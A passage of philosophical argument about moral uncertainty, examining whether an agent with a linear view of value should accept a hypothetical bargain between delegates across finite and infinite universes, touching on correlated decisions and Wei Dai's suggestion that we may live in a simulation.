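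She has more reason to accept it if she thinks rational agents follow whatever policy would have been best before they learned where they were. She might also get something in return if her decisions are correlated with those of other agents. If agents who hold bounded views in large universes keep their side of the bargain only when agents like her keep theirs, then her giving way is evidence that the linear view has more control elsewhere. If she believes neither of these things, the imaginary bargain gives her no reason to give up real good.

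The terms of a trade between delegates are also uncertain, because they depend on how likely the delegates think large universes are and how much bargaining power each has. If infinite universes are possible, a linear delegate might trade away all her influence in finite universes for a slightly larger share of the infinite ones. She would then have no influence in a universe like the one we appear to live in. On some views, value grows faster than the amount of good, and delegates for those views would give up more than the linear delegate would for influence in the largest universes.

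She could also question whether our universe is small in the relevant sense. Dai suggests that we may be living in a simulation run in a much richer universe, and that our descendants might find a way to influence that universe. He isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, since the only course he draws from it for now is that civilization should get better at philosophy before acting on such possibilities. If such influence is a real prospect, it isn't clear that a linear agent is in the kind of universe her delegate would have given away.
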